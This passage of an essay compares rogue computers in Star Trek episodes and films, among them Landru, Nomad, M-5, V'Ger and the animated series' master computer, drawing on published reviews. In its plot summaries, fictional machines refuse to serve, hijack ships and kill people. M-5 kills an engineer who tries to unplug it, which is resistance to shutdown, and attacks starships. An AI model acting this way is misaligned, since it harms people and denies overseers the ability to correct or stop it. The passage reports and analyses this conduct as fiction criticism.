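| Nomad (1967) | To find life and destroy whatever is imperfect | Flawed "biological units" | Learns of its own errors, and destroys itself |
| M-5 (1968) | To survive and take over dangerous work | Lives to protect | Accepts that it has committed murder, and shuts down |
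| Master computer (1973) | To stop entertaining guests and meet other machines | Slaves of the starships | Changes its mind, and survives |
| The *Enterprise*'s computer (1974) | Fun at the crew's expense | Targets for jokes | Falls for a trick, and returns to normal |

Landru is a computer that rules a planet whose people live in dazed contentment. It issues orders in the name of the original Landru, a long-dead leader who took them back to a simpler life after a terrible war. It brainwashes newcomers and starts to drag the *Enterprise* out of orbit. Kirk and Spock tell it that there is no life without creativity, so by stifling creativity it has become the evil it is supposed to destroy. DeCandido calls this the birth of two clichés, "the world-running computer and Kirk talking a computer to death".

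"Once Upon a Planet" has the first cliché and half of the second. It also reverses the dead founder's role. The computer on Landru's planet keeps running his program long after his death, whereas the master computer takes the Keeper's death as permission to stop serving.

"Once Upon a Planet" resembles "The Changeling" more closely. In that episode, Nomad, a space probe from Earth damaged by a meteor, has merged with Tan Ru, an alien machine built to sterilize soil samples. Their orders merged too, so Nomad now looks for new life and sterilizes anything imperfect. It has already killed almost everyone in a system of four billion people. It tolerates Kirk because it mistakes him for its creator, a programmer called Jackson Roykirk.

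Uhura's experiences in the two episodes are similar. She is singing shortly before each machine gets hold of her, and both machines have a low opinion of her mind. Nomad erases her knowledge, while the master computer only insults her. Both machines can also revive the dead, as Nomad does with Scott after killing him and the planet did with McCoy.

The machines in these stories respond differently to being corrected. Kirk tells Nomad that it was wrong to think he was its creator. Because Nomad believes that anything in error must be sterilized, it has to sterilize itself. The master computer is just as wrong about who built the starships, but it has no rule against being wrong, so it can change its plans.

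As a hijacker, the computer M-5 in "The Ultimate Computer" is the closest match to the one in "Once Upon a Planet". The scientist Richard Daystrom designed M-5 to run a starship with a crew of only twenty, and Starfleet tests it on the *Enterprise*. M-5 wins a mock battle, then destroys an unmanned freighter and kills an engineer who tries to unplug it. According to Myers and Atkinson's *Star Trek Re-Watch* (2010), it also lets Spock and Scott waste time disabling circuits it has stopped using. When four Starfleet ships arrive for a war game, M-5 attacks them in earnest and kills hundreds of people.

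M-5 has a kind purpose, which is to do the dangerous work of exploring space so that people needn't die doing it. Kirk gets it to say that murder is against the laws of man and God, then points to the dead aboard one of the ships. M-5 shuts itself down and leaves the *Enterprise* undefended. Spock suspects that it feels guilty and is committing suicide, as Reactor's *The Ultimate Computer* recounts.

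Doohan voiced both M-5 and the master computer, and D.C. Fontana, later the animated series' story editor, added Kirk's fear that a machine would take his job to the M-5 story. Atkinson wonders why nobody tried talking to M-5 before it attacked the other ships. In "Once Upon a Planet", Uhura starts arguing with the master computer while she is still its only prisoner.

Unlike Landru, Nomad and M-5, the master computer rebels in the ordinary sense of the word, because it is sick of its job and refuses to do it. The other three do most of their harm by following their instructions too faithfully. Landru keeps the peace, Nomad looks for life and sterilizes it, and M-5 protects itself so that it can protect people. M-5 does defy its operators, but only to continue the job Daystrom gave it.

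So Kirk's usual trick wouldn't have worked. He beats the other three by showing them that they have broken their own rules. The master computer has already rejected its rules, so Kirk can't use them against it and must offer it something it wants. The story gives Kirk little alternative to leaving the computer intact, though Siskoid's surprise that he does so is understandable.

Ex Astris Scientia's main review puts the episode in a different group, stories about superior machines with no grasp of reality that believe they must enslave humans. It gives "The Changeling" and "I, Mudd" as the clearest examples. This description doesn't quite fit even "The Changeling", because Nomad has no use for slaves. The androids of "I, Mudd" do plan to control people, by serving them so well that they can't manage without help. The master computer in "Once Upon a Planet" does have a poor grasp of reality,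 as the review says, but it thinks people are already slaves and wants to get away from serving them.

### The computer that plays jokes

Menville and Janson returned to a misbehaving computer in "The Practical Joker", which NBC showed on 21 September 1974. The *Enterprise* hides from a Romulan attack in a strange gas cloud. Afterwards glasses leak, cutlery turns to rubber, and Kirk's clean uniform has "Kirk is a Jerk" on the back. The jokes soon become dangerous. McCoy, Sulu and Uhura, the same three who go down first in "Once Upon a Planet", take refuge in the ship's recreation room, which simulates landscapes. The computer subjects them to a hidden pit, a blizzard and a maze.

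The room is more or less an indoor version of the shore leave planet, and a forerunner of the holodeck in later *Star Trek* series. But the computer running it misbehaves because the cloud has changed it, not because it is tired of serving the crew or plans to leave them. A second trip through the cloud changes it back. Kirk pretends to be terrified of the cloud, and the computer can't resist going there.

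In "The Practical Joker", which Menville and Janson wrote within a year of "Once Upon a Planet", Kirk tricks the ship's computer into returning to normal, and nobody asks whether it wants to. It has a sense of humor, holds a grudge against the Romulans and makes Kirk say "pretty please", so it seems to have at least as much personality as the master computer, which was allowed to keep its mind. The crew have a better reason this time, since they need the ship's computer to get home, whereas they could have left the planet alone. Still, the episode suggests that Menville and Janson hadn't settled on bargaining as the proper way to treat a thinking machine.

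### V'Ger and the exocomps

Muir points to two later stories about machines that become self-aware. One is *Star Trek: The Motion Picture* (1979), in which a vast machine called V'Ger approaches Earth in search of its creator. V'Ger began as Voyager VI, an Earth probe that vanished into a black hole.

Like the master computer, V'Ger takes the *Enterprise* for a living thing. It sends a replica of the crew member Ilia to study the "carbon-based units infesting" the ship, in dialogue quoted by Shmoop. V'Ger sees the crew as vermin, which is worse than the master computer's view of them as slaves, since slaves are at least useful to their owner. V'Ger also plans to clear the infestation from its creator's planet. It assumes that the creator must be a machine like itself, as Shmoop's *Technology and Modernization Quotes* points out.

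The master computer and V'Ger therefore both have to learn that people build machines. After learning this, the master computer goes back to work with better company, while V'Ger merges with a human being. V'Ger has also travelled as the master computer wanted to. It has "learned all that is learnable", a line quoted in a Tor.com essay on the film (2022), but still doesn't know why it was learning. That lends some support to Kirk's view that the master computer needn't leave home to find what it is looking for, although V'Ger, unlike the master computer, had the chance to see for itself.

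"The Changeling" is a more likely model for the film than "Once Upon a Planet". It has a lost Earth probe that comes back changed, and DeCandido's review of the film calls it the "unintended first draft". The review credits Alan Dean Foster as one of the film's two writers, and Foster had published his novella of "Once Upon a Planet" four years before the film. He therefore already knew the idea of a machine that mistakes a starship for a living being, but this doesn't show that he reused it.

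Muir's other example, "The Quality of Life", is an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* from November 1992. Exocomps are flying repair tools that Dr. Farallon has designed to make whatever tool a job needs and to learn from each repair, as DeCandido describes. When one appears to malfunction, the android officer Data examines it and gradually concludes that the exocomps may be alive, according to Jammer's Reviews' *The Quality of Life*. He then stops others from sacrificing the exocomps to save his captain and the chief engineer, even though this risks both officers' lives, as TrekToday's *The Quality of Life* summarizes it.

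Muir thinks "servitude", the master computer's word for its own life, could also describe the lives of the exocomps, which people use for hazardous work. The exocomps can't speak up for themselves, so they depend on Data, who has good reason to care how people treat machines because he is one. None of Kirk's officers takes the master computer's side before it seizes the ship. In the later episode, the crew finally let the exocomps choose whether to go on the dangerous mission, and they go. The crew thus apply Uhura's principle about agreeing to serve before any machine has had to revolt.

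### What Kirk has against computers

*Star Trek (1966-69)*, an essay about the live-action series published on a University of Southern California site, uses "A Taste of Armageddon" as one of its examples. In that episode, a planet fights its war entirely by computer simulation, and people whom the computers count as casualties report obediently to be killed. The essay argues that Kirk, who destroys the computers, is happy to use technology but won't accept human priorities coming second to a machine's. Spock says something similar in "The Ultimate Computer", where he calls computers "excellent and efficient servants" but says he has no wish to serve under them.

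By that standard, the planet in "Shore Leave" worked well once the Keeper had explained it, because the machinery put its guests first and they could forget it was there. The essay uses Mark Weiser and John Seely Brown's term "calm technology" for equipment like this, which stays in the background and needs attention only when something goes wrong. The master computer objects to this arrangement because its priorities have always come second. Kirk's experience with Landru and M-5 is little help here, since those machines had too much power over people, while this one thinks it has spent too much time serving them.

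Ex Astris Scientia's main review accuses Kirk of lying when he tells the computer, "No one rules the galaxy. Machines and men co-exist." The reviewer objects that Kirk has always seen machines as mere tools. "Lying" may be too strong a word for something Kirk says during a negotiation, but the machines on his own ship do take orders from men.

The essay also argues that when a *Star Trek* computer behaves badly, the fault lies with the people who made it. M-5 fits this argument well, because Daystrom copied his own unstable mind into it. The master computer is harder to explain this way. Its builders may have been careless to leave such a mind in charge of an amusement park, but it seems to have formed its belief that starships are alive on its own.

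McKee (2023), in *Malfunction and Transcendence*, counts Nomad among the many malfunctioning machines in *Star Trek* and notes that it shares the *Enterprise*'s mission of seeking out new forms of life. The master computer also hopes to find new life, although of a mechanical kind. DeCandido describes its trouble both as a malfunction and as growth beyond its programming. "Malfunction" is a fair description of an amusement park attacking its guests, but it fits less well with the computer's wish to travel and meet others of its kind, which Kirk's crew would recognize.
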